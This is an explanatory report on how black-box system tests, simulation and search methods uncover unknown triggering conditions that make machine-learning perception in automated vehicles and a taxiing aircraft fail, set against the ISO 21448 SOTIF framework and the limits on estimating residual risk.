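# Unknown unsafe triggering conditions in machine-learning perception: black-box system testing and the residual risk

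## What is an unknown unsafe triggering condition?

An automated vehicle senses its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Perception software turns the raw data into objects with positions and speeds. Developers now build much of this software with machine learning, training a model on labelled examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Such a system can fail even when every part works as built, for example when the sun is low behind a pedestrian or water droplets collect on the lidar's cover. Safety engineers call such a circumstance a triggering condition when it sets off a reaction that contributes to dangerous vehicle behaviour. The condition is unknown until the developers identify it.

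Safety assessment in the car industry has historically dealt mainly with malfunctions. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, covers hardware failures and design faults, on the assumption that a vehicle that meets its specification is safe. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, give two reasons why this assumption fails for automated driving. The road is an open environment, so a specification may leave out conditions that matter. Some functions, including learned ones, also have performance limits that engineers cannot remove.

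A newer standard, ISO 21448, fills the gap. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) published it in June 2022, after a provisional version in 2019. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which is the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that isn't good enough even when nothing in it is broken. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) note in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that UN rules on automated lane keeping require assessors to be competent in the standard, and that a German ordinance accepts compliance with it as a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

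### From a weakness to an injury

The causal chain in ISO 21448 begins with a functional insufficiency, a weakness in the system's specification or performance. ISO's example of a specification gap is an uncommon road sign that the designers left out of the specification. A sensor's limited range is a performance weakness. Either kind can have no effect for years until a triggering condition, a specific feature of a driving scenario, activates it. If the weakness is in one element, such as the object detector behind the camera, that element then produces a wrong output or none. The standard calls this an "output insufficiency"; for a perception element, it amounts to a perception error. In the standard's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's low accuracy, and the triggering condition is whatever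 circumstance led to the mistake.

A perception error does not always lead to hazardous behaviour. Zhang and colleagues describe a camera that loses the car in front for a single frame because of sudden glare. The tracking software, which follows objects over time, will very likely bridge the gap. Hazardous behaviour begins only when the error gets past such defences and the vehicle as a whole does something that can lead to harm, or fails to do something it should have done. Even then, harm occurs only if someone is in a position to be hurt, which is not the case when a vehicle fails to brake on an empty road.

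Putze and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, trace the full chain of events leading to harm with the example of a truck that carries plates of ice. The automated car behind it can observe the load only to a limited degree, which is a performance insufficiency. The ice on the truck is the triggering condition. Since the car does not register the ice, it keeps its usual distance, which is the hazardous behaviour. The hazardous event occurs only when the ice starts to fall while the car is too close. Emergency braking may still help until the impact. If it does not, the ice strikes the car and may injure the people inside, and that injury is the harm.

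The same truck can set off a different chain of events if the designers specified a poor evasive manoeuvre for falling loads. The falling ice is then the triggering condition, and the hazardous behaviour is the swerve, which may endanger a vehicle in the next lane or roll the car over. The same event can therefore be the last step before harm for one weakness and the trigger for another, so an analyst who stops after the first chain will miss the second.

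Putze and colleagues chose the example to fix a flaw in the standard's definitions. ISO 21448 defines "hazard" using the term "hazardous behaviour", which neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines. The diagrams in ISO 21448 suggest that the term means behaviour that may lead to a hazard and that arises when a triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency. But the standard defines both triggering condition and functional insufficiency in terms of hazardous behaviour, so the definitions are circular. SOTIF also lacks a clear definition, because the standard defines it in terms of hazards and functional insufficiencies.

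To remove the circularity, they start from harm, meaning physical injury or damage to health, which can be defined without the other terms. A hazard is then a potential source of harm, as worded in ISO/IEC Guide 51, an older general guide. Hazardous behaviour is behaviour of the function that can lead to a hazard, and the definitions of triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies follow from there. These definitions matter because anyone who wants to estimate how often triggering conditions occur needs a rule for what counts as one. Putze and colleagues concede that consistency alone does not make the terms useful. The standard equates the intended function with the specified function, but what society demands, what the engineers meant and what they wrote down can all differ.

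Under these definitions, whether a circumstance is a triggering condition depends on the machine. Fog, for example, is a triggering condition only for a machine that misbehaves in fog. ISO therefore calls a circumstance a "potential triggering condition" until someone has established that it can make the machine misbehave.

### Four classes of scenario

ISO 21448 sorts the scenarios a vehicle may meet into four areas by whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether the developers know about them.

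| | Safe (not hazardous) | Unsafe (hazardous) |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Discovering a scenario in area 3 (unknown and unsafe) moves it to area 2 (known and unsafe). The vehicle is as dangerous as before, because only the engineers' knowledge has changed. Engineers move the scenario to area 1 (known and safe) when they improve the function or restrict its use, for instance by keeping it off certain roads. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the provisional version, already includes these moves and sets the goal of shrinking area 3 as far as an acceptable effort allows.

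*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes how a scenario moves from area 3 to area 1 in simulation. When a generated layout makes the navigation software violate a safety boundary, the tool flags an area 3 scenario. Safety engineers then enter it in area 2, develop a mitigation and argue that it belongs in area 1. Strictly speaking, the scenario leaves area 3 as soon as someone reads the log, because it is then known.

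Retraining a detector can also add conditions to area 3. The new detector may fail where its predecessor succeeded, and that failure remains unknown until someone tests the detector there.

*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that in the 2022 standard's diagram of four areas, the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, which also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how severe the outcome is. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF* (2023) reasons that fewer unknown hazardous scenarios mean less risk. This is true if other things are equal, but the number of scenarios removed doesn't determine how much the risk falls. Removing a hundred very rare scenarios from area 3 could reduce risk less than removing one that occurs every winter. Developers can evaluate the risk case by case in area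 2 but not in area 3, where the standard relies on statistical testing.

### Three ways of not knowing

Zhang and colleagues, who surveyed 86 papers on the search for critical scenarios, trace unknown critical scenarios to either an unknown factor or an unknown combination of known factors. An intermediate case, in which the factor is well known but its effect on the machine is unexpected, deserves separate treatment.

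An unlisted factor is the plainest case. Some towns alert drivers with an optical illusion, a drawing on the road surface of a child running into traffic. ISO mentioned in 2019 that such a drawing can fool a vision system into detecting an object that does not exist. A developer whose list contains lane markings, vehicles and children could easily have no entry for a picture that imitates a child. (Every example in print has of course stopped being unknown, at least to those who read it.)

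Rain is on every list of triggering conditions, but its effect on a particular learned detector may still be unknown. Patel and Jung (2026) show this for lidar in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*. Their detector consists of several separately trained networks, and it discards detections on which the networks disagree too much or show too little confidence. Patel and Jung set the cut-off in one condition so that the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones stayed below a limit, then applied it unchanged in another. When the condition changed to rain or to far distance, the share exceeded limits they had fixed in advance. The usual summary measure of how well uncertainty separates right detections from wrong ones did not fall in rain, so a developer who watched only that measure would have had no warning.

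This result assumes that every lidar frame is an independent observation, but successive frames from one drive resemble each other. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, their two public datasets were too small to show whether the limit held. The safe conclusion, which they also draw, is that meeting a target in one condition is no evidence of meeting it in an untested one.

Unforeseen combinations are harder to imagine because each factor looks harmless on its own. In another of ISO's examples, a detector recognises a person on a skateboard as a pedestrian. The software then rejects the object because it fails a plausibility check, which developers added to make the system more reliable, by moving too fast for a pedestrian. The list includes people and speed, but not this combination of them.

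How an event is classified depends on how detailed the developers' list is. Ice on a truck is an unlisted factor if the list includes trucks but not loads or ice, but a combination if it includes all three. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Developers can test each listed factor for its effect. They can also enumerate combinations in principle, though the work grows rapidly as the list gets longer. They can discover a factor nobody has thought of only by exposing the system to the real world, or to a simulator rich enough to contain that factor by accident.

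### Searching before the first test

Developers identify hazards before testing begins, considering only what the vehicle might do wrong and not why. *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (2020) describes one procedure. Analysts take a driving scenario, write down the desired behaviour, and introduce deviations such as unwanted braking or steering. Experts then check each deviation for the three elements of a hazard: a source, a target and an initiating mechanism.

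The next step is to search for causes. According to Putze and colleagues, the standard requires a systematic analysis of potential insufficiencies and triggering conditions based on expert knowledge, but leaves the choice of supporting methods fairly open. Engineers can use several methods from older fields. Fault tree analysis starts from the unwanted event and works backwards through the combinations of causes that could produce it. Failure modes and effects analysis works forwards from each part's possible failures to their consequences. Systems-theoretic process analysis looks for unsafe control actions, including ones that arise when every component works as intended.

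Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, describe such a search for a small robot vehicle with four lidars and an emergency brake. Its operating domain, the set of conditions it is designed for, is a straight one-way road with a fixed obstacle at the end. They built a database of conditions that branches from broad headings to specific ones: environment, then weather, then snow, then heavy snow. They discussed with experts and developers how each relevant condition would affect sensing, the algorithms, the decision and the brakes. Heavy snow might shorten the lidar's range so that the robot detects the obstacle too late. Fog particles might register as objects and cause unnecessary braking. Heavy rain might lengthen the stopping distance without affecting perception. In the first round they added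 only one condition at a time, which makes causes easy to identify but leaves combinations untested.

A more formal approach uses an ontology, a structured catalogue of concepts and the relations between them. In *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency*, Xing, Jia and colleagues (2022) made one catalogue of things in the road environment and another of the stages of perception, from the emission of a laser pulse to the classification of an object. For each pairing of a thing with a stage, they asked what the worst plausible case would do. For an automated road sweeper with one camera and two lidars, they identified 87 potential triggering conditions from seven sources of trouble. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) crosses layers of the operating domain with 21 driving behaviours for a similar purpose.

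Xing and colleagues then staged 20 of the 87 on a campus road, with real leaves, cartons and pedestrians. Fifteen had an effect:

- Two led to near collisions, which a safety driver prevented. Water droplets on the lidar cover caused one, and a thin rod sticking out from the roadside the other.
- Six led to risky behaviour. In most of them the camera failed to recognise a pedestrian, the lidar reported a static obstacle, and the sweeper tried to drive round a person who might have started walking.
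- Five made the vehicle hesitate near pedestrians.
- Two caused odd behaviour without danger.

For a desk exercise this is a good yield, and it shows that a systematic search can find real weaknesses before they cause an accident. But the team picked the 20 as typical cases, so we cannot use the 15 hits to estimate the rate among the other 67. Testing listed conditions also cannot show how many are missing from the catalogue, and the 87 conditions form 3,741 pairs. Xing and colleagues say that their method cannot guarantee that every condition it generates is valid, and that they still lack a reliable way to decide which are worth testing.

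### Why learned perception escapes the lists

The emergency brake on the small robot suits this kind of analysis because experts can reason through how it works. Laser points fill a grid, and the brake engages if an occupied cell is too close. Snow creates ghost points that fill cells, so the robot brakes. Experts cannot reason through a trained neural network this way. Xing and colleagues call a theoretical analysis of the recognition algorithm impractical and rely instead on the features that recognition presumably needs, such as texture, colour and shape.

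Their own results hint that such reasoning has limits. The sweeper behaved riskily when traffic barrels hid a pedestrian's legs, but only hesitated when the pedestrian also wore clothes of a similar colour to the barrels, which ought to be harder. This is weak evidence from one vehicle on one road, and the difference may be chance. Still, conditions that seem harder to a human may not be harder for the model.

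The underlying problem is that correct behaviour is hard to specify. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) gives the example of the requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road". To make it testable, engineers would have to state which characteristics constitute a pedestrian, from what distance and behind how much cover the system must detect one, and how many consecutive misses it may make before the vehicle acts unsafely. For all but trivial tasks, they cannot specify the right output for every possible input. Machine learning is attractive because the training data stand in for this missing specification. But a fault tree requires a statement of correct behaviour from which to measure deviations, and here much of that statement exists only as labelled images.

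In machine-learning perception, the weaknesses come from the data or the design of the model. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) lists biased and incomplete training sets among the causes, and erratic reactions to new events and inconsistent behaviour on similar inputs among the results. An analyst cannot find these weaknesses in a block diagram. For example, if the training images contain few people seen from behind at dusk, the developers may never have noticed the gap.

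*What's Really Different with AI* (2025) illustrates the link with a case where the analysis succeeds. A vehicle passes parked cars and cannot correctly predict the behaviour of a pedestrian hidden between them. The specification does not cover occlusion, and the triggering condition is a person in the hidden area. In a conventional system, engineers would amend the specification and the code. With learned perception and decision-making, one possible remedy is to add occlusion scenarios to the training data, perhaps with labels for the occlusion itself. Engineers then have to test whether the model has learned the intended behaviour.

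### The claim about black-box tests

A black-box test uses only the inputs and outputs of what is under test. To test a whole system this way, testers run the chain from sensors through planning to action and judge what the machine does. This report examines Burton's claim that such tests can uncover unsafe triggering conditions that nobody knew about, but support only a limited argument about the residual risk from such conditions, meaning the risk that remains after all safety measures. According to Burton, the argument is limited by the complexity of the operating domain and by properties inherent in the learned model.

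Failures of learned models are not spread evenly across inputs, so even a large sample of tests can miss the inputs where failures cluster and give a poor estimate of the failure rate. Developers also can't fully describe how often each situation occurs on real roads, so a test pass rate only approximates how the vehicle will perform in service. Burton concludes that pass rates will typically not suffice on their own, and that developers need further evidence that the model's weaknesses stay within bounds.

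The paper argues this from definitions and a causal model, illustrated with a pedestrian detector, and reports no experiment. The two parts of its argument need different evidence. One well-documented discovery is enough to show that black-box tests can expose an unknown condition. Judging how much the tests reveal about the conditions still hidden requires some knowledge of how often those conditions occur and how severe the consequences are.

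## How does a black-box test of the whole system expose one?

Testers run the whole system through hundreds or thousands of concrete situations and look for unsafe outcomes. They don't need to predict what might go wrong, so an unsafe outcome can point to a triggering condition they hadn't identified.

### The test loop

Testers first decide which features of the situation may vary, and over what range. *MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving scenario by the car's start and destination, the path and speed of every other road user, and the weather. Choosing one value for each feature produces one concrete test. Testers can draw the values at random or let a search algorithm choose them based on earlier results.

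A simulator then renders the scene as the car's sensors would record it, producing images for the cameras and point clouds for the lidar. Testers can also stage the scene physically. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes tests on a track with equipment such as an articulated pedestrian dummy. Simulation costs less and can't injure anyone, but its scenes differ from real ones.

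Next, the software drives the simulated car. In a modular system, perception produces a list of objects, prediction estimates where they will go, planning picks a path, and control turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. The simulator moves the car accordingly and renders the next frame from its new position. The test is therefore a closed loop, in which an early error changes what the sensors record later. In Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, perception typically receives ten frames a second from each sensor, so the software has about 450 chances in a 45-second run to make an error or recover from one.

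At the end, the testers score the outcome. The simplest score is a pass/fail rule, such as "no collision", but it counts a near miss the same as an empty road. Testers therefore often compute a margin as well. Wang and colleagues use the smallest distance between the car's outline and any other object's outline during the run, so zero means a collision. How runs compare depends on how the margin is defined. This one ignores speed, so a car that creeps past a parked van at 30 centimetres scores worse than one that misses a cyclist by a metre at high speed.

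### Why judge the machine and not the detector?

Testing perception alone would be simpler. Testers can replay recorded sensor data through the perception software and compare its list of objects with a trusted reference. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) surveys this open-loop approach. Developers can run many versions of the software on one recording. They can also measure the range at which perception detects an obstacle and check whether it classifies the obstacle correctly, which they cannot do from the car's path alone. But the recorded scene does not change in response to the car's actions, and testers cannot tell from a list of errors alone which ones matter for safety.

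Many perception errors do not make the whole system fail. Wang and colleagues took 100 scenarios that the Pylot driving system had completed normally and corrupted the output of its perception module by randomly resizing or shifting the box around each detected object. The system failed in 3% of runs with errors of up to 10%, in 6% with errors of up to 20%, and in 19% with errors of up to 50%. Random jitter is mild because it partly averages out over time, so these failure rates do not apply to objects that the detector misses entirely.

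Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, studied missed objects in Apollo. They generated 1,200 short simulated scenes. In the 300 where camera and lidar worked together and the search aimed to activate new parts of the networks, Apollo detected the median pedestrian in only 30% of frames. Yet they found 11 rounds with a bad outcome, mostly collisions. That count is a minimum, because each scene lasted five seconds and they extended only selected ones to 45 seconds.

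Whether errors lead to an accident depends largely on their timing. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) extends the causal chain of ISO 21448 with a model of errors over time, the SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model (STEAM). Its central concept is the hazardous error sequence, a series of errors in one element that together cause hazardous behaviour. Missing an obstacle in a single frame rarely causes such behaviour, but missing it in many consecutive frames during the approach can.

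Their main example is a car at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) with a stationary vehicle 117.5 metres ahead. The car brakes gently to stop 5 metres short. To stop from speed *v* within a distance *s*, it needs a deceleration of *v*²/(2*s*). At the start, with 112.5 metres to go, that is 1 m/s². If the car kept its speed until 28 metres remained, it would need 4 m/s², and at 14 metres it would need about 8 m/s², which is all its brakes can deliver. Whenever perception loses the vehicle ahead, the car stops braking and may speed up. When perception detects the vehicle again, the car brakes harder to compensate, as long as it has braking power in reserve.

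Czarnecki and Kuwajima calculate that interruptions totalling less than 1.97 seconds cannot cause a crash in this scenario, whenever they occur. At ten frames a second, the full stop takes 150 frames, and missing fewer than 19 of them cannot cause a crash. With more misses, the outcome depends on when they occur. Two interruptions totalling 4 seconds lead to an impact at 6 metres per second, and so does a single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment.

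They checked the reasoning on a real driving stack in a simulator, in a shorter stop of 56 frames. The stack's tracker keeps an object in memory for nine frames after the last detection. They suppressed the detections for a number of consecutive frames, at the moment their model identified as the worst, and ran each case 100 times. With 23 missed frames no run ended in a collision, with 24 frames 17% did, and with 27 frames all of them did. Their model had put the safe limit at 16 frames because it assumed, cautiously, that the car accelerates as hard as it can during the gap. (Zero collisions in 100 runs is still compatible with a crash rate of up to about 3%.)

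An average score for the detector does not show this difference. Over 150 frames, a detector that misses every fifth frame has the same average as one that misses 30 frames in a row. A tracker like this one bridges all the single-frame gaps, but the 30-frame gap may cause a crash. One of Apollo's collisions followed such a pattern. In the four seconds before the impact, Apollo detected the pedestrian in only 45% of frames. Detection became reliable about half a second before the collision, too late to stop.

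### What the choice costs

Whole-system tests are slow. The 500 runs of the braking check took 7.5 hours on one desktop computer, or 54 seconds each. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) estimated how long it would take to test a taxiing aircraft from every starting point on a grid with 101 values for each of three coordinates. At 6 seconds a run, the total was 67.5 days for one runway at one time of day. Each additional factor multiplies the total time by the number of values tested for it.

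A second drawback is that a pass can hide an error. If the tracker fills a gap in the detections or the missed pedestrian happens to walk away, the run counts as a success and the detector's weakness doesn't affect the score. The circumstance behind the miss can still become a triggering condition when the developers change the tracker or allow a higher speed. Pham and colleagues limit this problem by logging the detector's errors as well as the outcome, which requires access to the messages inside the software.

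Conversely, a failure need not have anything to do with perception. Wang and colleagues ran two existing black-box test tools on Pylot and sorted the collisions they found by the module that had erred shortly before impact:

| Module in error before the collision | AVFuzzer | BehAVExplor |
|---|---|---|
| Perception only | 9 | 6 |
| Prediction only | 17 | 57 |
| Planning only | 23 | 9 |
| Control only | 2 | 3 |
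| No single module to blame | 47 | 190 |

Perception alone accounts for 15 of 363 collisions, about 4%. This share would differ for other systems and tools, and it depends on how large a deviation counts as an error. In most of the remaining collisions, several modules erred together. Pham and colleagues examined their bad outcomes by hand and also often found a chain of failures. In one type of collision, perception missed a pedestrian while Apollo was choosing its path, and the path ran too close to where the pedestrian stood. The number of collisions is therefore a poor measure of how often perception fails.

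### From a failed run to a named condition

A failed run records one accident with hundreds of details, most of them irrelevant. To identify a triggering condition, testers start by replaying the run. One replay may not be enough. In the braking check, the same 24 missed frames led to a crash in only one run out of six, so testers need several repetitions before they can say that a change made a difference.

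Testers then vary one factor at a time. *ROCAS* (2024), a method for analysing simulated accidents, automates this step by altering one property of one object until the accident disappears. Slowing the other car from 6.0 to 4.0 prevented one Apollo accident, and the analysis traced the fault to planning. Moving the other car from 13.5 to 13.0 on the map's x-axis prevented another, in which the fault lay in perception. Pham and colleagues did something similar by hand after Apollo turned left into a deer that it had never detected. They replaced the deer with a pedestrian of normal height, and Apollo did not collide.

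To locate the fault, testers can replace the perception output with the true state of the simulated world and run the case again. If the failure disappears, perception caused it. If it remains, either a later module caused it or failure was unavoidable from the starting state. Chakraborty and Bansal found such states, from which an aircraft would leave the runway even with perfect perception. When several modules err at once, this substitution alone may not identify the cause. Wang and colleagues therefore judge each module by the information it received. They count a planning error only if the planned path runs into an object that perception had reported.

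This part of the work is no longer strictly black-box, because substitution requires access to the connection between perception and planning. A system with a single network that maps images directly to steering has no such connection.

Testers then need to group similar failures, because a condition is more useful than a list of accidents. Apollo was also unreliable with a simulated turkey, which suggests that the relevant condition is "a small obstacle of unusual shape" rather than "a deer". Testers have to check this broader hypothesis with other small objects and in other places before they rely on it.

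Czarnecki and Kuwajima doubt that this is always possible, or necessary. A detector may miss an object because of its background, image noise, or a general look of the scene that nobody can describe. Proving the cause would require a second image that differs only in that respect. They suggest that developers instead divide the operating domain into classes of conditions and measure the rate of hazardous error sequences in each. Their objection is strong for recordings from real roads, but in a simulator the second image is often easy to make. Naming a condition is also useful in a way that measuring a rate is not, because engineers can collect training data for a named condition or keep the machine away from it.

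### A worked example: the taxiing aircraft

A 2020 study applied the whole procedure to TaxiNet, a simple experimental prototype. Boeing never intended to deploy it, so TaxiNet's failure rates are of historical interest only. A camera on the right wing of a small aircraft films the runway. A neural network uses each image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle it is pointing, and a hand-written controller steers accordingly.

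Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested it with VerifAI, a toolkit that generates scenarios and scores the results, connected to the flight simulator X-Plane. Boeing did not tell the testers at the University of California, Berkeley, which images had trained the network, so they could not aim at known gaps. They varied six factors:

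- the starting position across the runway, up to 8 metres from the centreline
- the starting position along the runway, up to 2,000 metres
- the starting angle, up to 30 degrees
- the type of cloud, from six options
- the amount of rain
- the time of day, from 6 am to 6 pm

Each run lasted 30 seconds. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Since many runs began further out, the testers gave the aircraft 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres and required it to stay there for the rest of the run.

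VerifAI turns such a rule into a margin, which it calls robustness. For Boeing's original rule, the margin is 1.5 metres minus the largest distance from the centreline. An aircraft that strays 1.2 metres at its furthest has a margin of 0.3, and one that strays 4 metres has a margin of −2.5. For the relaxed rule, the usual calculation works out the margin from each moment in the first 10 seconds to the end and keeps the largest, so a bad start does not count against an aircraft that recovers in time.

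TaxiNet met the rule in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1%. These rates apply to the testers' mix of starting positions and weather, not to normal airport operation, where few aircraft would start taxiing 8 metres off the centreline at an angle of 30 degrees.

To find out why the runs failed, Fremont and colleagues plotted the margin against each factor. TaxiNet consistently performed badly in the early morning, which they attributed to dim light. It also veered off the runway when it started about 1,350 to 1,500 metres along. They saw on the airport map that another runway crossed at about 1,450 metres, and confirmed from the images that the crossing obscured the painted lines.

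The third pattern was harder to explain. TaxiNet performed poorly from 2 to 3 pm under a clear sky, when the runway was bright and easy to see, and did better under dark clouds. It also did very well at noon, so brightness could not be the cause. When the testers compared images from different times, they noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. Clouds made the shadow much fainter. To test whether the shadow was the cause, they fixed the aircraft's starting position, removed the clouds, and varied only the time of day, running the series once with X-Plane's shadows on and once with them off. Without shadows, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

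Shadow was not among the six factors, and the results table had no column for it, but the simulator drew it based on time and cloud. The runs exposed the failure, but people had to look at pictures to identify the condition. The experiment makes this an unusually well-supported case of a black-box test uncovering an unlisted triggering condition, at least in simulation. The testers also replaced the network's estimates with the true values in the failed cases they had found, and the aircraft then met the rule every time, which showed that the network was at fault and not the controller.

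Finally, they retrained the network on new sets of simulated images, each the same size as the original training set:

| Training images | Runs that met the rule | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random draw from all conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread over all conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra weight on the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

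Retraining on the full range of conditions removed the dependence on time of day and cloud, but the crossing was harder to fix. Even when the training data included extra images of it, the aircraft typically strayed several metres there, and performance on the rest of the runway got worse. When the testers added images of the crossing to an existing training set and continued training a network that had succeeded in 82% of runs, its success rate fell to 73%. The best version still failed in 14% of runs, which Fremont and colleagues call clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system.

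### Later studies of TaxiNet

Other groups have since used TaxiNet as a test case. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) seeks guarantees for the loop of camera, network, controller and aircraft instead of sampling its failures. Chakraborty and Bansal still searched for failures, but they did so by recording the controller's response at each point of their grid, then using the aircraft's equations of motion to work out which starting points lead off the runway. This took about 6.5 hours instead of the estimated 67.5 days.

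Their most striking find was a painted strip at the side of the runway, which the network mistook for the centreline. When they covered the strip in the images with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft completed its run. It also succeeded from the same starting point at night, when the strip was too dark to see, although darkness caused failures elsewhere. In a random search, they needed an average of 145 simulations to find this failure once, so a tester who ran only 100 could easily have missed it.

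Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, extended the work to five runways, three times of day and two types of cloud. They found starting points from which the aircraft stayed on the runway despite a large network error, and others from which a small error led it off. The aircraft's shadow, visible in their evening images, had no significant effect. This does not refute the earlier finding, because their criterion was leaving the runway, not straying 1.5 metres from the centreline. They also used a separately published version of the network, and a triggering condition found for one version may not apply to the next.

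They too retrained the network on its failures. The set of starting conditions from which the aircraft left the runway shrank by 20%. But on a runway that supplied none of the added images, the new network did worse than the old one from some starting points. Some of its failures there involved another runway merging from the right, a feature absent from the added images.

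## How do search methods find failures nobody listed?

Random runs exposed TaxiNet's weaknesses because it failed in almost half of them, but better systems fail too rarely for this to work. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in a scenario where another vehicle cuts into its lane. They added random errors to the other vehicle's perceived position. In 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours, the truck never hit the other vehicle. When failures are this rare, testers let an algorithm choose each new test based on earlier results, so that more runs end in or near failure.

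### Three goals

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three goals for such algorithms. Let *x* be everything the tester controls in one run, such as the path of every other car or the sensor noise at each moment. Let *F*(*x*) be 1 if the system breaks its safety rule in that run and 0 otherwise. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of *x* in real operation, according to a model that engineers build from data or expert judgement.

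- To find any failure, the algorithm looks for an *x* with *F*(*x*) = 1. It usually does this by minimising a cost *c*(*x*), such as the smallest distance to another vehicle, until the system fails.
- To find the most likely failure, it maximises *p*(*x*) among all *x* with *F*(*x*) = 1.
- To estimate the probability of failure, it calculates *P* = E[*F*(*x*)], the average of *F* when *x* occurs as often as *p* predicts.

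The three goals can lead to very different answers. Suppose a car crashes when its radar drops out at three exact moments, and also whenever the sun is low behind a cyclist. Finding either crash meets the first goal, but only finding the low-sun crash meets the second. The third requires finding both and knowing how often each occurs. Corso and colleagues recommend the first goal for discovering unknown failure modes and the third for acceptance and certification. Burton's claim about black-box tests covers the same two uses, but success at the first goal is no evidence of success at the third.

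### From random draws to guided search

The simplest method draws *x* at random from *p*. The share of runs that fail is an unbiased estimate of *P*, but finding the first failure takes 1/*P* runs on average. If the system fails once in 10,000 runs and each run takes 54 seconds, as in the braking check described earlier, finding the first failure takes 150 hours of computing on average.

Combinatorial sampling spreads the tests more evenly. Four factors with three values each have 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen tests include every pair of values from different factors. They will expose any failure that depends on two values occurring together. They will miss most failures that depend on three, because nine tests contain at most nine of the 27 combinations of values for any three factors.

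Unlike either of these methods, an evolutionary search uses its results to choose new scenarios. It runs a set of scenarios, keeps the ones with the smallest safety margins, combines parts of them, changes some details at random, and runs the new set. A near miss can become a collision after a few rounds. Corso and colleagues note that these algorithms rely largely on rules of thumb and are not guaranteed to find the best solution, but can work well when the number of possible inputs is very large.

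Bayesian optimisation suits tests that are expensive to run. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, applied it to a neural network that detects runways in camera images. They fitted a statistical model, called a surrogate, to the results so far. For any untested *x*, the surrogate gives a predicted failure probability *f* and a measure of its own uncertainty. They then chose new tests in three ways:

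- They tested where the surrogate was most uncertain, giving priority to situations that are common in operation.
- They tested along the predicted border between success and failure. The product *f*(1 − *f*) is largest there: it is 0.25 when *f* is 0.5, but only 0.09 when *f* is 0.9.
- They tested inside the predicted failure region, again favouring common situations.

After each round they updated the surrogate, and at the end they used it to estimate the failure probability, since running it takes almost no computation. They report a more accurate estimate than earlier methods gave, with orders of magnitude fewer tests. In 2023 they were using the method to supplement the US certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft's learned components. The main limit is size, because fitting this kind of surrogate takes time proportional to the cube of the number of tests, and it works poorly with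 many factors. In the runway study, *x* had only two factors, the angle of approach and the distance to the runway.

### Stress testing with a learning agent

Adaptive stress testing pursues the second goal, the most likely failure. A learning agent disturbs the system at every time step and learns by trial and error which disturbances earn the highest total reward. Warner and colleagues used the following rewards:

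- log *p*(*a*) for each disturbance *a* while the run continues
- 0 when a collision occurs
- −*α* − *k*·*d* if the run ends without a collision, where *d* is the smallest distance to the other vehicle

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the agent gets its highest total reward from the collision with the most probable disturbances. The last reward directs the agent towards collisions. Warner and colleagues set *α* to 5,000 and *k* to 1,000, so the agent loses 7,000 points if the truck misses the other vehicle by 2 metres.

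In *How Do We Fail?* (2022), Delecki, Itkina and colleagues had already applied the method to perception itself. They added simulated rain to the lidar data from 123 scenes, each 20 seconds long and recorded in clear weather. They then ran the altered data through a neural-network detector, a tracker and a module that predicts where other vehicles will go. At each step the agent chose the random seed that a physics-based model used to generate the rain's effect, so it could choose among possible rain patterns but could not delete lidar points at will. The system counted as failing if it lost track of a vehicle, misplaced it by more than 2 metres, or mispredicted its future position by more than 15 metres.

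In heavy rain (20 to 40 millimetres an hour), the agent found a failure in 51.2% of scenes, compared with 25.1% for random search with the same number of attempts. The agent took 90 minutes per scene and random search took 60, so part of the gain came from more computing time. In lighter rain, the agent found a failure in 31.7% of scenes and random search in 22.1%. In one scene, the rain made a car that was accelerating straight ahead appear to be turning into the test vehicle's lane.

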